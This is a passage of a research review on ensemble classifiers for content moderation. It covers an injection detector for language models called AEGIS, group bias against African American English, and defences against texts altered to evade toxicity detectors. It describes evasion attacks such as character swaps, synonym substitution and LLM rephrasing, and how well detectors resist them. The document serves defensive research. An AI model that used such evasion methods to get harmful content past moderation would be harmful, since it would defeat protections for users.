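| 7 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 13 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 | 4.0 |

With three layers, AEGIS's default for one of its three test models, the bound on the false-alarm rate is higher than the 10% rate of a single layer, so it is not useful. With many layers, the bound is close to zero, but it holds only if the layers are independent. If the layers shared outcomes, the true rate at 25 layers would be hundreds of times higher than the bound.

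The layers of a language model are unlikely to make independent errors, because each layer works on the output of the one before it and much of the information passes through with little change. If a harmless sentence such as "Ignore the previous invoice" looks like a hidden command at layer 18, it is likely to look like one at layer 20. The layers also belong to a single model trained on one set of data, so they are likely to differ even less than Kohli's nine judges.

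Chen and colleagues say that layers far enough apart often capture different features, but they acknowledge that independence may not always hold, which would make the bound optimistic. Without independence, however, the formula is no longer an upper bound.

False positives did not disappear in their experiments. The table gives the false positive rate, in percent, for two models as the number of layers increases. The starting depth is where in the network the chosen layers begin, with 0.5 meaning halfway.

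| Model | Starting depth | 3 layers | 5 layers | 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Going from three layers to seven lowered the rate in two of the six settings and raised it in four. By default, AEGIS adds up the layers' scores instead of counting votes, so this result does not directly test the proof. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms on their calibration texts, so any benefit from extra layers should appear mainly as fewer missed attacks.

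The results for missed attacks were mixed too. Against an attack that combines several techniques, using seven layers instead of three reduced the miss rate on Llama 3.1 from 22.3% to 3.9% at a starting depth of 0.50, but raised it from 3.1% to 5.0% at a starting depth of 0.60.

AEGIS may still be a good detector, since its test results don't depend on the proof. On its main test model, Qwen3-4B, it missed at most 0.2% of attacks of any kind, with a false positive rate of 2.9% in the results table (0.29% in the text). To find out how far the bound applies, researchers would need to measure how often the layers raise false alarms on the same harmless texts, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

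## Does combining models reduce unfair treatment of groups?

Combining models can reduce group bias, but only if the models make different mistakes on texts by or about the affected group. Moderation models often make the same mistakes, partly because they learned from labels with the same bias. When they do, an ensemble can become more accurate overall while improving little or not at all for one group.

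### How large the gaps are

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, audited four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Clarifai's, Google's Cloud Natural Language, and Perspective, which comes from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. They used public comments labelled by the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation they mention, plus 1,147 political comments from Reddit. For each attribute they compared one majority group with all the other groups together. Their main measure was

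gap = |share of minority-group comments flagged − share of majority-group comments flagged|

The table gives the gaps for OpenAI's service, in percentage points. The last column covers comments that also mention a gender.

| Attribute | Majority group | Gap | Gap if the comment also mentions gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Gender | Male | 7.4 | – |
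| Ethnicity | White | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Disability | Physical | 3.3 | 6.5 |

OpenAI's service had larger gaps than the other three, and all four had their largest gaps on sexual orientation.

This measure doesn't count errors. If 30% of the comments about gay people were really toxic and 15% of those about heterosexual people were, a perfect classifier would have a gap of 15 points, while random verdicts would have none. Achara and Chhabra used random verdicts as their benchmark for fairness. They partly allowed for real differences with a second measure, which compares only comments that another model judged to be negative about the group. Google's service came closest to zero on both measures, but it also flagged far more comments of every kind. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 widened Google's gaps and narrowed Perspective's.

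Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues measured errors directly in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) by sending five million queries to five commercial services. All five missed too much hate speech that avoids slurs and obvious keywords, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenge hate speech, and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. OpenAI's ranked near the top in this audit but last in the other, which shows how much the choice of measure matters.

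Recent tests still find gaps between groups. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85.1% of hate speech about religion but only 73.0% of hate speech about sexuality. Its flags were also correct less often for sexuality (84.4% precision) than for religion (94.7%). In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the harmless texts began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." All but one of the detectors tested had the same problem.

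Some gaps between groups come from the test itself. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the language model GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4% on statements about Black people and at most 3.6% on statements about any other group. But 8 of the 13 false positives were on reclaimed slurs, which the benchmark includes for only some groups. Black users would still lose those posts, but because the model mishandles reclaimed slurs, not because it tends to flag any mention of Black people. Gaps in missed hate speech are harder to attribute to the test, because they remained when only the group named in the sentence changed.

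### How members come to share a bias

Much of the older evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use. In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and the AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) traced this kind of error to training labels. In two widely used datasets, annotators had labelled tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive or abusive more often than other tweets. Davidson and colleagues compiled one dataset, of about 25,000 tweets, and Founta and colleagues compiled the other, of about 100,000.

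Sap and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each set. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the network trained on the Davidson tweets marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Comparing accuracy by group can hide this bias, because the same network was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). Nearly all the AAE tweets carried an offensive label, so a model that flagged almost everything in the dialect was usually right.

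To find out whether the labels were at fault, Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to label 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, annotators said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. That fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the result suggests that many original labels came from unfamiliarity with the dialect.

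Skewed labels affect every member trained on them. If annotators marked harmless AAE greetings as toxic, any model that fits the labels well will flag such greetings, and a more capable model may do so more consistently. Newer architectures don't solve this. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) reports the same gap in a newer model trained on the Founta tweets. Training each member on different data may not help either, because *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets.

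Voting and averaging leave such a shared bias in place, and stacking can make it worse. If one member was trained on fairer labels, its correct predictions would often count as errors against the skewed labels used to train the meta-learner, so the meta-learner would give that member less weight.

### Adding a specialist for African American English

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) tried to correct the bias with a specialized classifier in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*. Their system processes a tweet as follows.

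1. A general BERT classifier judges the tweet. If it finds the tweet harmless, that verdict is final.
2. If the general classifier flags the tweet, a separate model estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. Below 0.6, the flag stands.
3. At 0.6 or above, the specialist's verdict replaces the general classifier's.

The specialist is another BERT model. Halevy and colleagues first trained it to fill in missing words in unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it would learn the dialect, and then trained it on the AAE tweets in the labelled data. It handles only flagged tweets, so it can remove flags but not add them.

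The specialist's training labels were still heavily skewed. Across four datasets combined, annotators had labelled 94% of tweets in African American English (AAE) as toxic, compared with 36% of other tweets. What the specialist had learned about the dialect therefore had to outweigh the effect of these labels.

Each pair of figures in the table compares the general classifier alone (first) with the ensemble (second), in percent, averaged over ten training runs.

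| Test tweets | False positive rate, AAE | Miss rate, AAE | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8 → 26.2 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 96.5 → 96.4 |
| Founta | 22.9 → 18.3 | 0.1 → 1.6 | 94.3 → 94.3 |
| Combined, any toxic label | 30.0 → 27.7 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 91.5 → 91.4 |
| Combined, hate labels only | 3.5 → 0.8 | 52.4 → 79.5 | 94.3 → 94.2 |

False positives on tweets in African American English (AAE) fell in all four tests, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the Davidson test contained only 13 AAE tweets labelled harmless, and the Founta test only 17. In both, the drop was less than one tweet per run. On the combined data, AAE tweets were still 2.8 times as likely as other tweets to be flagged.

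The test on hate labels is more informative because it included more than 500 AAE tweets without a hate label. On this test, the ensemble raised about 15 fewer false alarms but missed about 13 more hateful tweets. Overall accuracy barely changed because AAE tweets were only about 5% of the test.

Halevy and colleagues argue that in some of the extra misses, the ensemble was right and the label was wrong. They examined all 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble got wrong in one run and judged that annotators had mislabelled six. This is a reasonable explanation for some misses, but the researchers knew the ensemble's classifications when they reviewed the labels. A stronger test would use new labels from AAE speakers who didn't know those classifications.

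### The risks of inferring dialect

The design also depends on a model identifying the dialect correctly. Three of the 17 errors were toxic tweets that this model had mistaken for AAE. Two of them attacked Black people, the group the system was built to protect. The general classifier had flagged both, but the specialist removed the flags.

A stricter cut-off of 0.8 would have kept all three tweets from reaching the specialist, but it would also have kept out many genuine AAE tweets. Only 7 tweets in the Founta test set reached 0.8, compared with 117 at 0.6.

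Dialect is also a weak predictor of an author's race. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 between inferred AAE and whether authors reported being African American. A Black author writing in another style would not benefit from the specialist, and someone else could imitate the dialect to get a more lenient review. The operator would also be inferring something close to race from users' posts, and many users might object. Halevy and colleagues' design limits this inference by checking dialect only in flagged tweets.

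### Training with a biased partner

Another approach combines models only during training, so it needs no dialect model once the classifier is in use. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) took this approach in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* to keep the main model from relying on a known shortcut, such as treating every swear word as a sign of abuse.

1. Train a deliberately biased partner that can use only the shortcut, for example by counting swear words.
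2. Keep the partner fixed and train the main model alongside it. For each class, multiply the two models' probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Adjust the main model to make this combined prediction more accurate.
3. Remove the partner and use the main model alone.

Suppose a tweet contains a swear word. The partner gives it a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and the main model, still undecided, gives it 0.5. The combined probability is

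(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the tweet is labelled toxic, the combined error is 0.1, compared with 0.5 without the partner, so the main model changes little. If the tweet is labelled harmless, the combined error is 0.9, so the main model changes a lot. The main model therefore learns mainly from tweets on which the shortcut fails.

Simple multiplication can overcorrect. In one of Clark and colleagues' artificial tests, the shortcut pointed to one of three answers at random, so an unbiased model would have given that answer a probability of about 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%. A refined version called learned-mixin, in which the main model sets the partner's weight for each example, brought the figure to 34.5%. The method also improved results by up to 12 points on image question-answering tests where the shortcuts no longer worked. None of these tests involved toxic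 language.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied learned-mixin to the Founta tweets in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. Pairing the classifier with a model that used only swear words reduced false positives on harmless tweets containing those words from 64.7% to 43.7%. It also reduced overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%, because swear words are often a real sign of abuse.

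A partner that used only the estimated dialect had much less effect. The table compares this method with three other ways of training the same model. The "hardest third" consists of the examples on which an earlier model had the least confidence in the given label. The last two columns show the share of tweets the models flagged in a separate sample, written by people who had reported their race. All figures are percentages.

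| Training data or method | F1 | False positive rate, AAE | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, Black authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets, ordinary training | 92.3 | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| All tweets, dialect partner | 92.3 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| A random third | 92.2 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| The hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| All tweets, some relabelled | 91.6 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 |

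The dialect partner reduced the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 points to 5.1. Discarding two-thirds of the training data at random reduced it to 5.0, so the partner's effect is too small to count as progress. Training on the hardest third of the data lowered false positives on tweets in African American English but barely changed the gap.

Relabelling worked best. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels and reduced the gap between authors to 3.7 points. F1 fell slightly, but the test labels had the same bias as the original training labels, so a fairer model's correct predictions could be counted as errors.

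Clark and colleagues designed their method for shortcuts that stop working outside the training data. It is less suited to incorrect labels, because the main model is still trained to reproduce them. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their GPT-3 rewrites in practice and recommend labels from speakers of African American English instead.

### Do ordinary ensembles help disadvantaged groups?

The methods above target a known bias. Two studies of image classifiers reached different conclusions about whether an ordinary ensemble, made by averaging retrained copies of one model, helps disadvantaged groups without being designed to.

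Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that combining models reduces unfair treatment of groups. In most of their experiments, the "groups" were the ten kinds of image that a single model classified worst, not groups of people. In a typical case, an ensemble of 20 copies raised accuracy on the worst ten from 22.0% to 28.1%, and on the best ten from 86.2% to 87.4%. Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five copies, but accuracy on the worst classes kept improving with up to 50.

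One experiment did involve people. Models had to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and very few of the training photographs showed blond men. Ensembling more than doubled accuracy for blond men, from 9.4% to 21.8%, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five of them.

Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembling can widen gaps between groups. They tested ensembles of ten copies on two sets of face photographs and one of chest X-rays, grouping people by age, gender and race. One measure was the difference in recall between groups. The table gives changes in percentage points for some of the face tests.

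| Photographs | Task | Groups compared | Change in accuracy | Change in recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Judge age | Men and women | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace | Judge gender | Young and old | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace | Judge age | Men and women | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace | Judge gender | Young and old | +0.9 | −0.6 |

Accuracy rose in every test, but the gap between groups widened in some and narrowed in others. When the models classified age in FairFace, ensembling improved recall for men and left it unchanged for women.

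The studies agree that an ensemble helps a group to the extent that its models disagree about that group. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, two copies of a model disagreed on 33% of images from the worst classes and 9% of those from the best, so the worst classes had more to gain. Schweighofer and colleagues found the largest changes in fairness where disagreement differed most between groups. They confirmed this by giving the models pictures of two different garments of the same type for one group and the same picture twice for the other. Only the first group, on which the models disagreed more, benefited from ensembling.

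The same thing can happen in moderation. Suppose three classifiers screen 1,000 harmless texts, of which 100 are in AAE. Each classifier wrongly flags 10% of the other 900 texts, independently of the other two classifiers. All three also flag the same 20 AAE texts, because they learned from the same skewed labels.

| Harmless texts | Wrongly flagged by one member | Wrongly flagged by a majority vote |
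|---|---|---|
| 900 other texts | 90 (10%) | 25 (2.8%) |
| 100 AAE texts | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| All 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 45 (4.5%) |

Overall accuracy on these texts rises from 89% to 95.5%, but the gap between the groups widens from 10 points to 17 because AAE users get as many false alarms as before the vote, while everyone else gets far fewer.

For other groups, a vote may narrow the gap, for example by removing some of the random errors that Gomez and colleagues found on texts about LGBTQ topics.

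Schweighofer and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the unfairness. Giving the ensemble's members different weights did not reliably help. Setting a separate threshold for each group worked better, because averaging had made the scores better calibrated. In the FairFace age test, separate thresholds brought the gap between men and women back to that of a typical single model and kept the ensemble's higher accuracy.

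Moderators would find this correction harder to apply. Separate thresholds require the system to identify which group each text belongs to. That is fairly easy if the text names the group, but identifying an author's dialect brings back the risks of Halevy and colleagues' design. The thresholds also depend on labels, so skewed labels would skew them.

### Evidence from text moderation

Few studies have directly tested how ensembles affect group bias in current moderation models. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) covers bagging, boosting, voting and stacking, and concludes that an ensemble's fairness depends on its members, but it does not focus on moderation.

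Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026) ran a closer test in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*. They asked Llama and Qwen language models whether social media posts would be offensive to each of eight groups, such as Black women or Asian men. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the label given by annotators from that group.

Each model judged every post four times, using a different prompt each time. One prompt was neutral, one told the model to imagine being a member of the group, one described the group's values, and one was tuned automatically. A meta-learner trained separately for each group then combined the four yes-or-no answers. Four such answers have only 16 possible combinations, so the meta-learner amounts to a small table with a verdict for each.

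The meta-learner did better overall than any single prompt. It also beat majority voting, even when Atil and colleagues used the test data to choose the best set of prompts for the vote. This suggests that learned weights can help a system reflect the judgments of different groups, even when every vote comes from the same model.

The prompts helped some groups more than others. None of the three group-specific prompts improved results for Hispanic women, who had labelled 65% of posts offensive, the highest share of any group. These prompts tended to make the models label fewer posts offensive, which moved their labels further from that group's.

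Atil and colleagues measured how well a system matches each group's opinions, not whether it makes equal errors on posts by or about different groups. An operator using their method would also have to decide whose judgment applies to each post. To test whether an ensemble treats groups more equally, the operator would need to compare its false positive and miss rates for each group with those of the best single member, using labels from people who know the dialects and communities involved.

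## How well do ensembles recognise text altered to evade detection?

Ensembles can do much better than a single classifier on altered texts prepared in advance. In the main experiment on this question, the most effective attack fooled a plain BERT classifier 75% of the time and an ensemble of five similar models 20% of the time. Much of the improvement came from a language model that rewrote each text before the five models scored it.

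### Training one classifier on altered texts

Adversarial training is a common defence that doesn't combine models. Developers alter their training texts using known attacks, keep the original labels and train the classifier on both the original and altered texts. For example, if "You are an idiot" is labelled "abusive", then "You are an id1ot" gets the same label.

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, tested adversarial training on toxicity classifiers. Their attack, ToxicTrap, makes small changes to a text's words, using a greedy search to keep whichever change helps most at each step. It succeeded more than 98% of the time against classifiers that can give a text several toxicity labels at once. Adversarial training made a classifier more robust, even against attacks not used in its training.

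A single adversarially trained model takes no more computation to run than it did before that training, but there is no other model to correct its mistakes. Developers can also adversarially train every member of an ensemble.

### Earlier ensembles

In *Assessing and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Predictive Analytics*, Li and Chai (2022) used an ensemble system called ARText to detect spam emails and fake reviews. ARText trains several neural networks on different random samples of the data, as in bagging, and adds altered texts to the training. The networks decide by majority vote. A respelling attack lowered the F1 of one unprotected neural spam filter from 82% to 44%.

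ARText weights its members' votes equally on every text. ARDEL, the system presented in *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024), adjusts the weights for each text. It combines models such as BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and a random forest (a set of decision trees) is the meta-learner that predicts their weights. A separate detector checks for signs of tampering, so that ARDEL can give less weight to models that are vulnerable to that kind of change. Waghela and colleagues report lower attack success rates than other defences had, but they tested ARDEL on news articles, film reviews and language inference tasks, not harmful content.

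A design that needs less computation keeps a single trained model and replaces only its last layer. *SHIELD* (2020) describes replacing that layer with several prediction heads, small classifiers that all use the same output from the earlier layers. The system combines the heads with partly random weights that depend on the text, so attackers who try one small change after another get inconsistent feedback about which changes help. Robustness improved by 15–70% across 14 black-box attacks, with little extra computation and no extra training data.

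However, the heads share every earlier layer, so if those layers fail to connect "id1ot" with "idiot", every head starts from the same poor representation. Random weights also do more to disrupt an attacker's search than to catch a text that already fools most of the heads.

### Rewriting the text first

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, combined several models with several versions of each text. Their system, ARHOCD, assumes that an alteration must keep the text's meaning, because otherwise the attacker gains nothing by posting it. It also assumes that the classifier can usually recognise that meaning in other wordings, because attackers have no reason to alter a text that already passes.

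ARHOCD processes a text in three steps.

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the text with a warning that it may contain misspellings, swapped synonyms or rephrased sentences. It writes several new versions with the same meaning.
2. Five classifiers score the original text and every new version. They are BERT and four related models: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT. With five rewrites, this produces a grid of 5 × 6 = 30 scores.
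3. The system takes a weighted average of the scores and flags the text if the result is above the threshold.

For "You are an id1ot", the rewrites might include "You're an idiot" and "You are so stupid". Both use ordinary words that the classifiers have probably seen in training. Rewriting may help less with euphemism. One of the paper's examples is a death threat reworded as "I would love to send you to heaven today", and a rewrite could easily keep the euphemism.

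The rewriting model can also make a text less harmful. Chai and colleagues chose an open Llama model because many advanced models limit how they respond to harmful material, as GPT-5.5 did in Jian and colleagues' test. In ARHOCD, harmless rewrites would lower the average score and help the original text evade detection.

Chai and colleagues prove that averaging should make the right verdict more likely. Suppose *M* models score a text and *N* rewrites. Each score has variance σ², and the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold by a distance δ. Then

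probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ² ÷ (*M*(*N* + 1)δ²)

With σ² = 0.09, δ = 0.2 and five rewrites, the bound is 62.5% for one model and 92.5% for five. But the proof assumes that all the scores are independent. If every pair of the 30 scores has a correlation of 0.4, the same method guarantees only 5.5%. The proof also assumes that the altered text has the same expected score as its rewrites, although the attacker chose the altered wording because it scores low. The formula therefore explains why averaging might help, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

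### Weighting the scores

Some of the 30 scores deserve more trust than others. Chai and colleagues start from two rules. A version of the text gets less weight if the models disagree about it, and a model gets less weight if its scores vary between versions that mean the same thing. Both rules use the variance:

starting weight ∝ exp(e^(−α × variance across models) + e^(−β × variance across versions))

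The constants α and β control how strongly disagreement reduces the weight. The table shows a smaller grid, with three models, two rewrites and both constants set to 10.

| | Altered text | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Variance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 29% |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.007 | 42% |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.056 | 29% |
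| Variance | 0.036 | 0 | 0.002 | | |
| Share of weight | 27% | 37% | 36% | | |

The plain average of the nine scores is 0.49, so the text would pass at a threshold of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.52, so the system flags it. The weighting gives the altered text less influence because the models disagree about it, and gives Model B more because its scores are steady.

The change is small by design. The exponent lies between 0 and 2, so the largest starting weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest.

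A model can also give steady scores that are wrong. If it gave every version of a text 0.1, it would have no variance and would receive the largest weight. By Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, variance is a good guide to accuracy only if the squared error of the average score is about the same for every model. Chai and colleagues checked this and found no significant differences between the five models' average scores over each test set. But ARHOCD sets its weights separately for each text, and models that agree on average can still differ greatly on a particular text.

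A small neural network then revises the starting weights. It learns from labelled texts which weights give the right verdict, with a penalty for moving far from the starting values. The network is a meta-learner, as in stacking, but it produces new weights for every text. Its only input is the grid of scores, so the words of the text affect the weights only through those scores. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the final score always lies between the lowest and highest scores in the grid. If all 30 scores are below the threshold, the text can't be flagged, whatever the weights.

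### Training the members and the weights in turn

Chai and colleagues use adversarial training for both the five classifiers and the network that weights them. They divide the training texts into two sets and repeat the following steps until the results stop improving.

1. Alter every text in both sets, choosing one of three attacks at random each time.
2. Train the weighting network on the first set while keeping the classifiers fixed.
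3. Train the classifiers on the second set while keeping the weighting network fixed.

The sets are separate because the weighting network would otherwise give too much weight to classifiers that had memorised their altered training texts. Stacking uses held-out folds for the same reason.

Operators who can't retrain their classifiers can skip the third step and train only the weighting network. Chai and colleagues found that this gave worse results than training both.

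### Results with and without rewriting

The main results come from PHEME, a set of 6,425 tweets about nine news events. Journalists labelled each tweet as a rumour or not. Chai and colleagues kept 643 for testing and used four attacks.

- DeepWordBug substitutes, inserts, deletes or swaps characters.
- TFAdjusted finds the words that matter most to a classifier and replaces them with synonyms.
- TREPAT has a language model rephrase parts of the text, then searches for a combination of the resulting edits that fools the classifier.
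- ExplainDrive uses a method for explaining classifiers' verdicts to find the most influential words, then alters them in several ways.

The attack success rate here is the average of the share of altered rumours that the system accepts as non-rumours and the share of altered non-rumours that it labels as rumours. A system that flagged everything would score 50%, so indiscriminate flagging can't produce a good result. But the rate alone isn't enough to tell how many rumours got through.

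The first experiment tested the rewriting with plain averages, before adding the learned weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over 20 runs.

| System | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 56.86 | 58.28 | 43.60 | 74.95 | 74.95 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 50.64 | 48.70 | 39.67 | 63.41 | 63.41 |
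| BERT, text cleaned by Llama | 19.42 | 20.98 | 19.80 | 34.54 | 34.54 |
| BERT with several rewrites | 16.02 | 16.36 | 23.34 | 31.91 | 31.91 |
| ARText | 24.23 | 21.35 | 23.59 | 26.97 | 26.97 |
| ARDEL | 21.04 | 18.75 | 20.18 | 26.95 | 26.95 |
| EnsSel | 17.07 | 15.96 | 24.43 | 21.86 | 24.43 |
| Five models with several rewrites | 12.08 | 15.22 | 14.95 | 19.68 | 19.68 |

For each text, EnsSel uses the member model whose prediction is least uncertain. Other researchers first built it for images. Chai and colleagues adapted it and the two older ensembles to use the same five models.

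Averaging over several rewrites of the text lowered BERT's worst result from 74.95% to 31.91%. A simpler method, in which Llama cleans up the text once before BERT scores it, was only 2.6 points worse in the worst case and did better against TREPAT. An older method that averages over random synonym swaps had a worst case of 61.43%. The quality of the rewrites therefore seems to matter much more than the averaging.

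Rewriting and extra models helped with different attacks. With BERT alone, rewriting reduced the success of the character and synonym attacks by about 72%, but that of TREPAT by only 46%, perhaps because a language model that restores ordinary spelling leaves another language model's fluent rephrasing largely intact. Adding four more models then reduced the success of the synonym attack only slightly, from 16.36% to 15.22%, but reduced that of TREPAT from 23.34% to 14.95% and that of ExplainDrive from 31.91% to 19.68%.

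The appendix also gives results for ETHOS, a set of 998 online comments labelled for hate speech, and for a third dataset of 10,319 posts from a white supremacist forum. The table gives the worst attack success rate for each system, in percent.

| System | Rumours | Hate speech | Extremist posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 74.95 | 68.23 | 70.65 |
| BERT, text cleaned by Llama | 34.54 | 39.99 | 44.83 |
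| BERT with several rewrites | 31.91 | 34.06 | 41.96 |
| ARText | 26.97 | 33.16 | 32.74 |
| ARDEL | 26.95 | 34.12 | 44.24 |
| Five models with several rewrites | 19.68 | 26.20 | 30.98 |

The combined system had the lowest worst-case rate of these systems on all three, but its lead varied. On extremist posts it was less than two points better than ARText, which takes a simple vote and needs no language model. ARDEL's adjustable weights brought no clear benefit over ARText's equal votes, as the two systems performed equally well on rumours and ARDEL was much worse on extremist posts.

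The hate speech result is the least certain because the test set has only 100 texts, so the seven-point lead over ARText amounts to about seven texts. Repeating the experiment 20 times doesn't solve this, because it measures variation between training runs, not between samples of text.

### What each part of ARHOCD contributes

A second experiment tested the full ARHOCD system, with learned weights and adversarial training. The system had trained on three known attacks, DeepWordBug, TFAdjusted and TREPAT, but not on a new one, ExplainDrive. Its F1 after the attacks was 84.85% on the known attacks and 82.03% on the new one. The table shows how the attack success rate on rumours, in percent, changed when Chai and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system.

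| Version | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARHOCD | 10.59 | 13.16 |
| Adversarial training for the classifiers only | 11.25 | 13.89 |
| Learned weights without the variance rules | 11.24 | 14.21 |
| Variance rules without the learned revision | 11.29 | 14.04 |
| Fixed weights | 11.83 | 14.80 |
| Most confident classifier for each version | 12.07 | 16.48 |
| No adversarial training | 13.64 | 16.80 |
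| XLNet alone | 13.56 | 23.05 |
| BERT alone | 14.88 | 30.67 |

The elaborate weighting contributes little. Replacing it with fixed weights raises the attack success rate by 1.24 points on the known attacks, or roughly eight of the 643 test tweets, and by 1.64 points on the new one. Adversarial training makes a larger difference, of 3.05 and 3.64 points respectively. It helped as much against the new attack as against the known ones, in line with Bespalov and colleagues' result for single classifiers.

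Using five models instead of one made the largest difference on the new attack. XLNet, the best single model, let through 23.05%, compared with 13.16% for the full system. On the known attacks, the difference was about three percentage points.

A rough calculation shows how far the models' errors cancelled out. The second row of the next table gives the error rate that a majority vote of five models would have if each model made errors independently at the average single-model rate.

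| Attack success rate (%) | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five models used alone | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Majority vote if errors were independent | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Full ARHOCD | 10.6 | 13.2 |

On the known attacks, combining the models removed about a third of the errors, far fewer than if the models had erred independently. This fits the evidence from Kohli and others that models tend to fail on the same texts. On the new attack, ARHOCD did slightly better than five independent voters would, which is surprising for five closely related models trained on the same tweets. Part of the reason may be that ARHOCD averages scores instead of counting votes, so one confident model can outweigh several unsure ones. Each classifier may also have learned more when trained as part of the ensemble than when trained alone. If so, the table of results with parts removed overstates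 the benefit of combining models alone.

Chai and colleagues gave the competing methods whatever parts they lacked, such as extra models or several versions of each text, and this narrowed ARHOCD's lead. On the new attack, they name a method with an attack success rate of 15.38% as the strongest competitor. The upgraded ARText, a simple vote that used synonym swaps for its extra versions, did slightly better, at 15.11%. ARHOCD beat it by about two percentage points. An operator who combined several adversarially trained models without learned weights would probably keep most of the benefit.

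Results from the two experiments shouldn't be compared. The researchers added nothing to ARDEL, which already had every part. Yet on the rumour data, ExplainDrive's attack success rate against ARDEL was 26.95% in the first experiment and 16.29% in the second, and ARDEL's F1 rose from 69.8% to 76.7%. The altered texts or the training must have differed. The fall from 19.68% for plain averages to 13.16% for full ARHOCD therefore doesn't measure what the weights and the adversarial training added.

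### How demanding were the tests?

Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know the details of the detector, but their second experiment was less demanding. They prepared one set of altered texts for the known attacks and one for the new attack, and every system classified the same texts, which can't have been tuned against each of a dozen systems. The formulas for the first experiment also refer to a single altered set for each attack. The low success rates are good evidence about texts prepared against another classifier or with a standard tool, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps revising a post until the complete system passes it.

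The new attack, ExplainDrive, also resembled the known ones. It chooses which words to alter in its own way, but then makes changes at the same levels that the other three attacks cover, so a system trained on misspellings and synonyms is partly prepared for it. A new slang term or a coded phrase would be a harder test.

The rumour data may also make the task easier because 229 of the 233 tweets about one event, labelled Prince-Toronto, were rumours. A classifier can do well on such tweets by recognising the event, and the words that identify it are likely to remain after both the attack and the rewriting. Hate speech offers fewer such cues, which may be one reason all the ensembles in the table did worse on the other two datasets.

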